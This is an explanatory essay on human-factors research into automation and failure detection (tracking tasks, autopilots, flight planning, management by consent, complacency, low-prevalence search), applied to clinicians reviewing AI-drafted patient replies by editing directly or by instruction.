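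On the awareness measures, the levels of automation differed only in how well players understood the situation. Players understood it better when the computer made or shared the selection, including under full automation, whereas Endsley and Kiris had found the opposite. Kaber and Endsley attribute the improvement to a lighter workload, which left players more time to look at the targets. Under automated decision making, players understood the situation relatively well but recovered badly, so awareness while the automation is working doesn't guarantee a quick recovery when it stops.

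Each of these comparisons rests on little data. If each student did only the four trials, there were 60 trials with failures, or about six for each level.

### Noticing a change in the controls

Older research directly measured whether people noticed a failure, which neither of those experiments did. It used tracking tasks, in which someone moves a control stick to keep a cursor on target. The experimenters changed how the cursor responded to the stick without warning, and people had to report the change. By 1969 Laurence Young had found that people watching somebody else's display took two to five times as long to detect such changes as people doing the tracking.

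That comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from being busy or from seeing the effects of one's own actions. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, describe a way to separate the two. A third group held a stick and believed they were steering, but they saw a replay of somebody else's errors, so their movements had no effect. According to van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, the people who were steering noticed the change in about one second, those whose stick had no effect took about 50% longer, and the observers took three to five times as long.

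In this version, being busy seems to account for most of the advantage. A second experiment had a different result. This time people started off in real control, and the display switched to a recording two seconds before the change. They detected the change within a second on about 70% of runs. With the stick that had no effect, people needed three to five seconds to reach the same proportion, about as long as when they only watched. The two experiments show that real control helps a lot, but their results conflict on whether moving a stick without real control helps at all.

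Wickens and Kessel's 1977 experiment, reported in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, became one of the standard references. Five male flight students used a stick to follow a target moving in two dimensions. At unpredictable moments the stick became sluggish, so that it mainly controlled the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed. In other trials they watched an autopilot do the tracking. The researchers had tuned the autopilot to be about as accurate as each student. Each student faced 30 failures in each condition, and a detection counted if it came within six seconds.

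People detected failures considerably faster when they were steering, and later writers usually cite the study for this result. But they also detected fewer failures. The five students caught an average of about 48% of failures when steering and 69% when watching, and all five did better when watching. False alarms were only slightly more common when they watched, at about 14% of the intervals without a failure compared with 12%, so they weren't just pulling the trigger more often. Wickens and Kessel call steering "only slightly less accurate", based on a measure that combines hits and false alarms. For a reviewer with no six-second deadline, the share of failures caught matters much more than the speed.

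The report's explanation is that the person steering gets an early signal through the hand. When the stick becomes sluggish, people start moving it differently, and they can feel the difference. But these movements also partly correct the problem, which makes the visible error smaller. Detections while steering came quickly in the first second or so and then tailed off, as this explanation predicts. The statistical support is modest, though, because even for people who were steering, the visible error best predicted how fast they responded, and hand movement came second.

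Later experiments by the same pair favored steering more clearly. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested 18 people and found that those who steered detected failures faster and more accurately. People who had learned by steering were also better at detecting failures when they later watched, but practice at watching did not help people who later steered. This transfer may explain the earlier hit rates, because the five flight students had alternated between the two tasks and could use what they learned by steering when they watched. In the 1977 report, Wickens and Kessel had predicted that steering would have a bigger advantage if different people did each task.

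### Landing an aircraft

In a more realistic task, pilots detected failures better when they watched than when they flew by hand. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, had professional pilots make simulated approaches in very poor visibility. The pilots either monitored the autopilot on both the lateral axis (left and right) and the pitch axis (up and down), flew one axis by hand while the autopilot handled the other, or flew both by hand. On some approaches, a fault slowly took the aircraft off course, with a lateral fault producing a deviation of about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds.

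The pilots detected faults significantly faster on an axis they were monitoring than on one they were flying. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this literature, puts the number of pilots at 15 and adds that they missed failures only on axes they were flying by hand. Workload was lowest when the pilots monitored everything and highest when they flew. (Gawron's review has the workload result the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

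The results of a recent experiment fall somewhere in the middle. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. The pilots thought they were assessing the simulator's realism. Each pilot encountered a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

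| Problem | Average detection time by hand | Average detection time on autopilot | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine failure | 20.8 s | 20.4 s | Not significant (p = .888) |
| Icing | 69.8 s | 77.7 s | Borderline (p = .058) |

The cues differed more than the detection times did. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed the engine failure from a pressure gauge. When flying by hand, 13 first noticed it from the way the aircraft was moving or the need to correct it, and seven from the gauge. Flying by hand gave pilots this extra information but probably drew their attention away from the gauges, and for the engine failure the two effects on detection time roughly cancelled out.

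No gauge showed the icing. On autopilot, eight pilots noticed it only when the aircraft began to stall. Two pilots noticed it just as late when flying by hand, even though they must have been pushing the nose down more and more to stay level. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think these two pilots were correcting for the ice without realising it.

Editors may do the same with text. An editor who feels that something is off about a sentence may tidy its grammar or soften its tone but leave the false claim in place. The next reader then has even less reason to doubt the claim, because the sentence reads better.

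### Workload and the feel of the controls

Two differences between the studies explain much of the conflict. Landing an aircraft takes far more attention than following a dot, so pilots who were flying had less to spare for checking. The failures also differed. In the tracking tasks the stick itself behaved differently, which the person holding it could feel, whereas in the landing study the aircraft drifted gradually while the controls worked normally, so pilots could feel little through the controls.

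The guidance display in the landing study probably made matters worse. Van den Eijkel explains that when a fault affected an axis the pilot was flying, the display itself steered the pilot off course. Pilots who followed the display carefully were therefore following faulty guidance. Active involvement is unlikely to expose a fault in the information a person is acting on. Someone who polishes an AI draft by hand is in much the same position if the draft's basic claim is wrong.

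William Rouse proposed a rule in 1981 that fits most of these results. As Gawron reports it, controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough capacity to use those cues. Otherwise, controlling the system only adds to their workload.

Both halves of the explanation are open to some doubt. Ephrath and Curry tried to separate the effect of workload from that of flying or monitoring, and concluded that whether people flew or monitored had the larger effect. Wickens and Kessel added a second tracking task to see whether more workload would remove the advantage of steering, and it didn't. Gawron describes a 1978 experiment in which Kessel and Wickens tested the role of the hand by comparing a stick that resisted movement with one that didn't. If people were relying on the feel of the stick, failures should have been harder to notice without resistance,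 but it made no difference. People could still sense where their hands were and how they were moving, so this rules out only the simplest version of the explanation.

The kind of extra work also matters. In experiments from 1980 that Gawron summarises, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were watching, and a second tracking task made them worse when they were steering. Checking a draft is mostly reading and thinking, so other reading and thinking should interfere with it most. Direct editing adds the work of composing a sentence, while editing by instruction adds the work of composing the instruction and then reading the result. It isn't obvious which interferes more.

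### The argument for direct editing, premise by premise

The argument from these experiments to editing needs three premises:

1. Acting on a task keeps people more aware of the situation than watching does.
2. People who are more aware notice more errors.
3. Editing by hand counts as acting, and editing by instruction counts as watching.

If all three are true, direct editors should miss fewer errors.

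Premise 1 is true in some tasks. Endsley and Kiris's results support it, as do those of Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), who had people steer a simulated cargo ship along the Baltic coast. Using the autopilot reduced awareness, as did a high workload, and the two effects added up. People's ability to anticipate what would happen next suffered most, whereas Endsley and Kiris found that understanding suffered. The box game is the main evidence against the premise, since players understood more when the computer did some of the choosing. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that making decisions about a task, by typing or otherwise, improves awareness, provided the decisions leave enough time to look around.

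**Premise 2** is less secure than it sounds. In the box game, awareness and recovery did not go together, and the flight students caught fewer failures when they were steering. Another problem, specific to text, is that a reviewer can be fully aware of what a draft says without knowing that it is false. More awareness would not help that reviewer, nor would it have helped the surgeon who noticed the doubtful "one week" in the hair-washing advice and let it through.

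Awareness seems necessary for correcting errors, even if it isn't sufficient, because people can't correct a sentence they haven't taken in. A defender of direct editing could make this point, but the primary care doctors in Biro's experiment could edit by hand and still left most of the faulty drafts uncorrected.

Premise 3 is the weakest for errors already in the draft. Until they find something to change, reviewers who edit directly and reviewers who give instructions both only read and judge the machine's text, which Kaber and Endsley would class as passive information processing. The cataract surgeons could edit drafts directly, but they left many unchanged.

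A person who gives instructions does more than watch. Someone who tells the system to replace "six hours" with "two hours" has compared the draft with the correct advice and chosen a remedy, which is most of the mental work that Endsley and Kiris thought kept people engaged. A direct editor also has to word the correction, which might help them remember it but happens too late to help them notice the error.

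One experiment suggests that people make fewer errors when they have to enter the readings for a diagnosis themselves. Gawron describes a study by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two computer aids. One aid required students to enter readings from the affected systems, and the other made the diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the automatic one. When the researchers took the aids away, students who had been entering readings also approached the problem in a more structured way.

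The useful activity there was working with the evidence before accepting a conclusion. In a review, the equivalent might be looking up the fasting time before reading what the draft says about it. Reviewers could do that whether they edit directly or by instruction, but neither workflow requires it. If the result carries over to text, requiring reviewers to check the source would reduce missed errors more than requiring them to type their own corrections.

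### Introduced errors are a closer match

Premise 3 holds up much better for errors introduced during the correction. The direct editor makes the change, while the indirect editor has to find out what the system did. If the system removes the second sentence when the surgeon meant the third, the surgeon is like a pilot whose autopilot has done something unexpected.

In the icing experiment, the aircraft's control column moved whenever the autopilot adjusted the controls, and some pilots kept their hands on it while the autopilot was flying. They detected the icing 23 seconds earlier on average than pilots who didn't. Only two of the 13 who held the column discovered the problem after the stall had begun, compared with six of the other seven. The pilots chose for themselves whether to hold the column, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so. Still, the result fits the idea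 that people who watch do better when they can follow what the machine is doing. A change display gives that kind of information to someone who edits by instruction, as it did for the cataract surgeons.

In the engine failure, 13 pilots again had their hands on the column, which moved as the autopilot compensated, but nobody named it as the first cue. People can have their hands on a signal without registering it, especially if another one reaches them first, and this limitation probably applies to change displays too.

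Making a change and checking it are separate tasks, even when one person does both. People who make a change themselves can also miss their own mistakes, as the slips in the hand-edited cataract answers show.

### A text stands still

The experiments involved systems that kept moving. In the tracking task, a failure disappeared if nobody reported it within six seconds, and an iced-up aircraft stalled after about a minute and a half. Noticing a failure two seconds sooner matters in such cases. A reviewer can still catch a wrong sentence on a second reading, so results about speed have little bearing on text unless the reviewer is in a hurry, as many are when they have dozens of patient messages to answer.

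People steering a moving system also learn how it normally responds. After ten minutes, they know how the stick should feel and can notice a fault when that feel changes. Reviewers get no such baseline from a draft, since reading four accurate sentences about eye drops doesn't help them sense whether the fifth, about needles, is true.

Another difference is that in most of these experiments, the people steering had been running the system themselves before the fault appeared, whereas neither kind of reviewer wrote the draft. The equivalent of the person at the controls is a doctor who writes the reply from scratch, so the experiments are more relevant to comparing writing with reviewing than to comparing two ways of correcting an AI's text. Even then they wouldn't settle much, because a doctor who writes from scratch doesn't have to find the model's errors but may introduce new ones.

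Much of the out-of-the-loop research concerns taking over from automation, which is a different problem from noticing that something has gone wrong. An air crash near Cali in Colombia involved both. As Endsley recounts, the crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R was a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the right course but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close the ground was.

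The same kind of misread instruction could easily happen in editing, as could the narrow focus on the part that had visibly gone wrong. The delay would do much less damage, because a draft, unlike an aircraft losing altitude, doesn't get worse while the reviewer works out what the system has done. The reviewer can restore the previous version or start again.

Skill is harder to dismiss because it affects whether people notice errors at all. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, learning to steer made people better at watching, but learning by watching didn't make them better at steering. If writing works like steering, a doctor who has answered hundreds of patients' questions should be good at reviewing AI answers by either method, and a trainee who has only ever reviewed them should be worse at it. A one-afternoon study of experienced surgeons can't test that. The skills in the tracking experiment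 were also much narrower than a doctor's knowledge, which comes from treating patients as well as writing to them. Still, having trainees write some replies themselves before they start approving AI drafts would be a simple precaution.

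## Pilots and dispatchers reviewing plans proposed by a computer

Planning a flight resembles editing a draft more closely than steering does. A computer can propose a complete route, which a person can accept, change or replace. The information stays available instead of disappearing after six seconds, and the planner can check the route against weather charts.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a planning program. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. After about 90 minutes of training, each pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud. In each, storms threatened the planned route and the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do.

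In all three versions, pilots could sketch a route on a map by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the program filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. In the second version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start that the forecast showed as free of turbulence and precipitation.

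### The route between two storms

The researchers chose the third case because the program handled it badly. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with scattered thunderstorms along the way, some too high to fly over. By default, the program suggested an eastern route between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of another. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged, but the program treated the forecast as certain. A western route was safer, though it had some moderate turbulence near the end.

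| Version | Closest equivalent in writing | Pilots who chose the eastern route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sketching only | Writing from scratch | 1 of 10 |
| Sketching, or asking for a route within limits | Asking for a draft | 3 of 10 |
| Both tools, plus a route suggested at the start | Receiving a draft | 4 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that in the same experiment one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four out of ten and one out of ten. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = .30, so chance could easily produce a difference that size.

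In the second version, the program proposed the eastern route when a pilot asked for no turbulence and no precipitation, and the western route when a pilot allowed a little of each. The stricter request was not necessarily safer, because the program applied it to a forecast that might be wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who tells a language model to remove every uncertain statement from a draft could get back a reply that is confident and wrong.

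### How far the match with editing goes

In the second version, pilots set their limits before the program had proposed anything, so it resembles asking a model to write a first draft more than correcting a draft by instruction.

Only the third version resembles reviewing, and it allowed both kinds of correction. A pilot who disliked the suggested route could draw a different one by hand or change the limits and let the program find one. So the experiment compares having no draft, asking for one and being handed one. It can't show which way of correcting a draft is better, but it does show that people can accept a poor proposal even when both methods are available.

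One pilot with the third version compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan before looking at any weather. The pilot then sketched a western route by hand and found moderate turbulence on the last third of it. Drawing this alternative did not keep the pilot from going back to the computer's eastern route, though in the debriefing the pilot said the western route was preferable.

Documents are probably harder to review than routes. A route is a single decision, whereas a page of text can contain dozens of separate claims, any of which could be wrong. The pilots also had the weather data in the same program as the route, while a draft reply to a patient often comes with nothing to check it against.

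People may not use evidence even when they have it at hand. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which student volunteers made errors about 65% of the time when a computer prompted them to do the wrong thing, even though the flight instruments contradicted the prompt. Airline pilots might do better.

### What a proposal does to the person who sees it

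The first case, a flight from Portland with a line of storms ahead, shows most clearly how a proposal affects people's thinking. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. In each of the two versions that could find routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route. Of the ten pilots who had to sketch, two chose that route and six chose one further from the storms. The difference was statistically significant (p < .004).

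Layton and colleagues explain this result by what the pilots had to look at. A pilot sketching a route built it one leg at a time. At one navigation point, the pilot had to zoom in to decide whether to turn south towards the destination or stay north for longer. The close-up showed how near the southern leg came to the storm, which led the pilot to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

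The researchers hadn't expected this. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but hadn't realised that the prediction applied to this case. They admit that they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots who were given a route.

Pilots who could get a route from the computer also considered fewer alternatives in this case. Four of the ten sketchers plotted routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots did. But a proposal may do harm even when it doesn't narrow the options people consider. In the Texas case, nine of the ten pilots who started with a suggestion plotted more than one kind of route, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask for a route, and four of them still chose the bad one.

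The error was in how the pilots judged the routes. Several rejected the western route because of one fault, the turbulence, and then fell back on the eastern route without asking whether the storms beside it might move. They had come to treat the computer's suggestion as the default and looked for faults only in the alternatives, so even a poor suggestion could be accepted. The pilots weren't blindly trusting the computer, and Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for what happened.

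A follow-up, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997), suggests that the effect starts even earlier. It reported results from 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. An early suggestion from the computer influenced how people assessed the situation as well as how they evaluated the options, and a poor suggestion could strongly push them towards a poor decision.

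This means that some of the harm from AI drafts is done before the reviewer corrects anything. A doctor writing a reply about fasting before surgery has to recall the number of hours, whereas one who reads "six hours" in a draft only has to decide whether it looks acceptable. That is an easier test to pass, as with the surgeon who kept advice because it was "not completely wrong". Neither editing directly nor instructing the AI makes reviewers recall the answer themselves when they don't doubt the sentence.

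### Whether good proposals make up for bad ones

The flight-planning data support one defense of AI drafts, that most proposals are good and people working alone make plenty of mistakes. In the second case, a flight from Oakland, the best route went north of the storms, where there were tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, on a route that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers hadn't looked at the wind map. All ten pilots who started with a suggestion went north.

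Some people who planned by hand also made poor decisions in the Texas case. One sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have. Another chose the dangerous eastern route without the computer suggesting it, by picking each leg separately and never comparing whole routes. Layton and colleagues conclude that keeping people involved by limiting automation is too simple a principle. In the other three cases, all the routes that pilots chose were acceptable.

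Whether suggestions are worth having therefore depends on how often they are poor and how much a poor one costs. Suppose one suggestion in 20 is as bad as the Texas route, and the rest are as helpful as the Oakland one. Using the pilots' choices as rough rates, the effect of showing suggestions on 100 flights would be:

- inefficient routes avoided: 95 × (0.4 − 0) = 38
- extra dangerous routes chosen: 5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 1.5

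Suggestions are better unless a dangerous route is more than about 25 times as bad as an inefficient one. An airline could easily think that flying between two growing thunderstorms is more than 25 times as bad as landing eight minutes late. The assumptions also favor suggestions, because suggestions helped most in the Oakland case. With only ten pilots per version, the rates are very uncertain.

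The same trade-off applies to replies to patients. AI drafts seemed to raise average quality in the cataract study, which is a good reason to use them for questions where the worst mistake is a clumsy sentence, but a weaker one where a rare error could injure someone. The result supports having a draft, but it doesn't show whether reviewers should correct it directly or by instructing the AI.

A proposal also leads people to make the same mistake, which averages don't show. In the Texas case, the sketchers' routes varied much more than those in the other two groups. If two reviewers see the same wrong draft, the second is less likely to catch what the first missed than if each had started from a blank page.

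Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from a route-planning system called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The cataract surgeons, by contrast, left most drafts unchanged. The tasks are very different, but part of the gap may arise because a dispatcher who ignores a suggestion keeps the existing plan, while a surgeon who makes no changes sends the AI's text.

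### Letting the person go first

If seeing a proposal first is part of the problem, one solution is for the person to do the work and the computer to critique it. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of this with medical technologists who identify antibodies in blood samples. The technologists misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases when an expert system critiqued their work than when they had no computer support.

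A preliminary study by Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich is closer to the question of editing by instruction. It compared a system that critiqued technologists' work with one that completed parts of the analysis on request. The 32 technologists made 29% more errors with the second system. This is some evidence against handing steps over to a computer, but the critiquing system also provided a second check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doing the steps by hand.

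For patient messages, the equivalent would be for a doctor to write the reply and a model to check it for problems, which gives up most of the time savings. Doctors would keep more of those savings by looking up the key fact before opening the model's draft.

Layton and colleagues also suggest having the computer offer the best route of each kind and making the pilot choose. A reviewer who saw two drafts with different fasting times would at least know that the number needs checking. But the researchers warn that people may fixate on the options they are given. Two drafts from the same model could also easily contain the same error.

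### Approving what the automation is about to do

Pilots judged a plan in the flight-planning experiment, but in other cockpit tasks they judge what the automation will do with an instruction. A reviewer who has just asked for a rewrite is in the same situation. Under *management by consent*, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine acts only if a person approves.

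In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well this approach works in a study of 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed and stopped.

The conflicts were of the two types that Olson and Sarter (1999) define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong because it either breaks another restriction on the flight or is impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want, doing too little, too much or something different.

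Pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a change of runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, on the assumption that they no longer apply, although they do if the new runway is parallel to the old one. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check only for the changes they expected.

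A reviewer who asks a model to change "six hours" to "two hours" may check the result in the same way, finding "two hours" and moving on without noticing that the model has also dropped a warning about eye drops. Direct editing mostly avoids this error. But the equivalent of a goal conflict can occur in either workflow, since a reviewer who is mistaken about the fasting time can also type the wrong number by hand.

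The surgeons in the cataract study generally caught the system's unwanted deletions, which seems to contradict the cockpit results. Feedback probably explains much of the difference, since the surgeons' software highlighted every change and Olson and Sarter partly blame poor feedback for the pilots' misses. The surgeons were also checking their own instructions on a few sentences, while the pilots were checking a controller's instructions during a descent.

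Time pressure may affect editing by instruction more than direct editing, because the reviewer checks the rewrite last, when a busy reviewer most wants to finish. Olson cites a review which found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy.

Entering an instruction by hand may also help people notice that it's wrong. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots had a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. These pilots were less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working properly. This result favors direct editing, but only for the parts of a draft that the reviewer retypes.

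Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation that apparently covers the same experiment, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The effect of low trust is odd if people miss errors because they trust machines too much. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so have a poorer idea of what it will do. If so, making reviewers more suspicious of AI drafts won't help much unless they also learn how the system tends to go wrong.

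## Missed failures when automation is usually right

In most of the experiments described so far, reviewers checked material with many faults. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, for example. A hospital that uses AI drafts every day would want a far lower error rate, and current models may well achieve it on routine questions. Reviewers would then read good drafts nearly all the time and might get worse at catching the few bad ones.

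### Two hours with an automatic monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while a program watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, and participants had to notice those themselves. The share it caught stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

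After about 20 minutes, people using a program with constant reliability were noticing substantially fewer of its misses than people using one whose reliability varied. This suggests that people check less once they think they know how a program behaves. The comparison doesn't show that high reliability causes complacency, because some of the constant programs were consistently unreliable.

When monitoring was the only task, people noticed the misses very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. Complacency appeared only when other work competed for their attention, which fits the emphasis on attention in the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Someone with three tasks saves effort on the automated one, which is sensible most of the time and may be why experts do it too.

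The cataract surgeons had nothing else to do while they answered questions, so they resembled the people who only monitored. A doctor clearing messages between appointments is more like the people with three tasks, and would probably miss more errors whether editing directly or by instruction. Editing by instruction might make this slightly worse, because the reviewer may start something else while waiting for each rewrite.

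The review also found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when a doctor sends a false sentence from a draft. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a doctor doesn't notice that the draft left out a warning about eye drops. The missing warning is hard to spot because nothing in the draft draws attention to it. The review found automation bias in teams too, which is another reason not to expect too much from a second reviewer.

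The 1993 result applies only partly to drafts because the program was itself a checker. It most resembles a tool that highlights doubtful sentences and leaves the reviewer to find any it missed. People could also ignore the aircraft's systems entirely while they worked on the tracking and fuel-management tasks, whereas reviewers usually at least skim a draft before sending it.

### Ten minutes of doing the job by hand

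Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a possible remedy in a similar simulation with three half-hour sessions. In one group, everybody took over engine monitoring from the program for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back. In another, people took over only if they had been catching too few of the program's failures. Control groups left the monitoring to the program throughout.

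All the groups caught few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that had ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual work, so it can't show whether the improvement would last a day or a week.

The experiment also can't show why the manual period helped. Doing the job may have refreshed people's skill, which would fit Kessel and Wickens's finding that practice at steering made people better at monitoring. Or the interruption may simply have made them more alert. The experiment can't rule this out because its control groups had no other kind of interruption.

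The participants took over the whole of the automated job. For a reviewer, that would mean writing some replies from scratch, which reviewers who edit by instruction could do just as easily, so this isn't evidence for direct editing. Writing short answers from scratch wouldn't add much time. If the cataract surgeons had done so for one answer in nine, their average time with direct editing would have risen from 27.9 seconds to about 30.6. The loss of quality might matter more, since colleagues gave the surgeons' unaided answers lower ratings.

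### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also miss rare things without automation. In a visual search experiment, a person looks for a target, such as a letter T among many Ls, and reports whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and co-workers, people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of searches, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

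People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a game in which they looked for 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who is good at catching American prices in drafts for Indian patients could therefore still often miss a wrong fasting time that appears once in a thousand drafts.

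Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One common explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching after fewer items, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) describe in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets present 10% and 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Both explanations could plausibly apply to someone who reviews many drafts in a day.

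A third, less worrying explanation comes from *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), which reports that people get into the habit of answering "no target" quickly and often realise their mistake just after pressing the key. When they were allowed to correct their last answer, they caught many of these errors. If reviewers make the same kind of mistake, giving them a few seconds to take back an approved reply would help a lot. But hasty key presses are unlikely to explain all the misses. Trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners also show the effect, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and attempts to reduce it have often failed.

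In the same paper, Becker and colleagues reduced misses of a rare target by adding searches that contained known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had been right. When people were looking for both a T and an O, however, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the added searches. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at items resembling the frequently added targets, but didn't look at more items overall. If this carries over to text, planting misspelled names in drafts would help reviewers catch misspelled names but would do little to help them catch wrong doses.

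Anyone who looks straight at a T among Ls recognises it, but a reviewer can read an incorrect "six hours" carefully and still think it's right. Miss rates from visual search therefore leave out a large source of missed errors in text. They are more useful for showing how misses change as errors become rare than for predicting how many errors a reviewer will miss.

### From one faulty draft in five to one in a hundred

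Suppose a drafting system improves, so that one draft in a hundred contains an error instead of one in five. Suppose also that reviewers miss 7% of the faulty drafts before the improvement and 30% after it. These are Wolfe's figures, and the first is probably too low because he measured it when half the searches had a target. In 1,000 drafts, at 25 seconds of reading per draft, the effect would be:

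| | One in five faulty | One in a hundred faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty drafts | 200 | 10 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Faulty drafts caught | 186 | 7 |
| Faulty drafts sent | 14 | 3 |
| Faulty drafts caught per hour of reading | About 27 | About 1 |

The number of faulty drafts fell by a factor of 20, but the number of faulty replies that reached patients fell by less than a factor of five. That is still a large improvement. Even a reviewer who missed all ten faulty drafts from the better system would send fewer than the 14 that got through before. The rarity of faulty drafts could cancel the benefit only if reviewers had missed fewer than 5% of them under the old system, and the doctors in Biro's experiment failed to fix two thirds.

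The low-prevalence effect is therefore a weak reason to avoid better drafts, but a stronger reason not to count on reviewers to catch errors as reliably as before. Someone who reviewed 40 drafts a day would meet a faulty one every two and a half days and, on these assumptions, would catch one every three or four days. The reviewer would get very little feedback, and an employer would have very little evidence of whether the reviewer is any good.

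The better system could also do more harm in total if people used it more often. A hospital that sent five times as many AI-drafted replies because the drafts had improved would send 15 faulty ones, up from 14. The remaining errors may also be worse on average, because a model that has stopped making clumsy mistakes could still make plausible ones, which reviewers find hardest to see.

For errors in the original draft, this applies equally to direct and indirect editing, because both reviewers have the same rare errors to find. The effect differs for errors introduced during correction. In the cataract study, the system went wrong on 3.7% of the instructions, and the surgeons generally noticed. If a newer model goes wrong on one instruction in 500, reviewers checking its rewrites will probably miss a larger share of the failures because they are rarer. By the same arithmetic as before, though,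 they would probably still end up with fewer introduced errors. Reviewers who type corrections themselves don't get this benefit, because a better model doesn't improve their typing.

### Pooling the experiments on degree of automation

Indirect editing also gives the machine more of the work, which should make failures more damaging according to the lumberjack rule. The main evidence for that rule is a 2014 meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

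Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis worked with rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and ranked them again by results, treating conditions as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages were:

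| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

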